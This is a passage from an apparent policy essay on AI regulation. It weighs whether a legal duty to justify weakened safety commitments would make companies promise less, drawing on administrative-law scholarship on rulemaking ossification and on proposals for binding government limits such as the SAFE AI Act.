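| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Required considerations; access to the record; reviewer; penalties and power to block models |

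The official proposals are strong on reviewers and remedies, the parts SB 53 most lacks. But they focus mainly on models and apply when a company trains or releases one. A company may rewrite a promise months before the new wording affects how it handles any model. Zhu's proposal covers such changes but gives nobody the power to respond. The two kinds of proposal would work well together, since an embedded evaluator who received a list of loosened commitments would know what to check.

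Reviewers may be in place before any of these laws. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Would companies promise less?

The main objection to the clause is that companies would make fewer or vaguer promises, because they would have to justify weakening or dropping any of them.

The incentive is real and easy to calculate. If the developer of the model that earns $20 million a day has a one-in-ten chance of someday needing to loosen a commitment and suffering a 30-day delay, the expected cost of making that commitment is $60 million. If the worst outcome is instead SB 53's maximum fine, the expected cost is at most $100,000. A promise that attracts a few good engineers and reassures some customers might be worth more than $100,000 to the company but less than $60 million.

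SB 53 already lets a developer respond this way. The law does not specify what standards or methods a framework must contain, but it requires the company to follow whatever it writes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The clause would increase the consequences of what a developer writes, and paragraph 1 would extend those consequences to every published document. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe it was impossible to build AI safely, "we would stop". A lawyer applying the clause would wonder whether that was a commitment, and would probably advise leaving it out.

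Administrative lawyers have argued about a similar problem for decades. Thomas McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) argued that demanding court review and growing requirements for analysis had made rulemaking slow and rigid. Agencies spent years preparing for lawsuits, left outdated rules alone because changing them took so much work, and turned to informal guidance that courts rarely reviewed. In a well-known example, Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst's *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) argued that defeats in court helped push NHTSA away from writing safety standards and towards recalling defective cars.

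In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee measured how many rules the government issued between 1950 and 1990 and how quickly it finished them, and concluded that the problem was neither serious nor widespread. Their evidence is better than a collection of anecdotes, but a count of finished rules can't show which rules officials would have written if courts had been more lenient.

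Even if the Yackees are right about agencies, their finding gives little reassurance about companies. A statute usually requires an agency to regulate, often by a deadline, so the agency must keep writing rules however burdensome the lawsuits are. A developer under no such requirement can stop making promises. Developers have also begun to use non-binding roadmaps and goals, which resembles the turn to informal guidance that McGarity describes among officials. The objection is therefore stronger against a duty on companies than against the duty on agencies.

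A promise can do good before a company breaks it. This counts against the reply, close to Williams and Freund's view of the pause commitment, that a promise a company would drop at the first inconvenience is no great loss. While its old policy was in force, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined that the model needed them. If a law had deterred the company from writing the policy in 2023, the public might not have had those protections.

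A better reply is for the legislature to set a minimum commitment for each kind of catastrophic risk: a threshold that an outsider could check, a test for it, and a stated consequence if the safeguards aren't ready. A developer could then not avoid the duty with a vague promise such as "We aim to act responsibly." Without that minimum, the duty would fall hardest on the most ambitious companies, since a company with a weak framework has few commitments to back away from.

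Even with the minimum in place, developers would be deterred from adding safeguards beyond it because they might have to defend withdrawing them later. Paragraph 7 should therefore keep an old commitment in force only if it belongs to the required minimum. For more ambitious commitments, the Office should be able only to order a better explanation. A developer could also label a new safeguard as a trial with an end date, and let it lapse on that date by listing it, without having to defend the decision. These concessions would make it easier for companies to drop some good commitments, but they would also make companies more willing to try them.

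Under this version, Anthropic's pause commitment would have had the stronger protection, because it stated what the company would do if its safeguards weren't ready. The promise to keep a list of capabilities would have had the weaker protection.

### Limits instead of explanations

Many people writing AI laws would rather set limits on developers than improve their explanations. Jacobs wants a law under which safety "never depends on a company's promise". Their case is strong, because a duty to give reasons lets a dangerous decision stand if the company argues well enough. A binding limit protects people from persuasive companies as well as careless ones. If California banned the release of any model that gave novices substantial help with a bioweapon, it would matter much less why a developer had changed its own threshold.

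It is difficult to know where to set the limit. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the source of SB 53's "trust but verify" approach, that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. The Carnegie guide warns that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, but also that waiting leaves people exposed. Anthropic had trouble with its own ambiguous thresholds, and a government that had written those thresholds into law would have had the same trouble and been slower to fix it. Explanations of why developers move their thresholds would help regulators choose better limits.

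Government limits would also put the duty to give reasons back on an agency. If the Commerce Department set a standard for bioweapons risk and later relaxed it, it would have to explain why, produce a record and defend the decision in court, as NHTSA did. For the most serious risks, that would be better than asking a company to give reasons as if it were an agency. Developers would still decide whether to do anything stricter than the standard required, and how to do much of the testing that showed whether they met it.

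For now, the choice is less stark because standards take time to write. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in about five months, so a developer could rewrite its commitments several times before the first federal standard applied.
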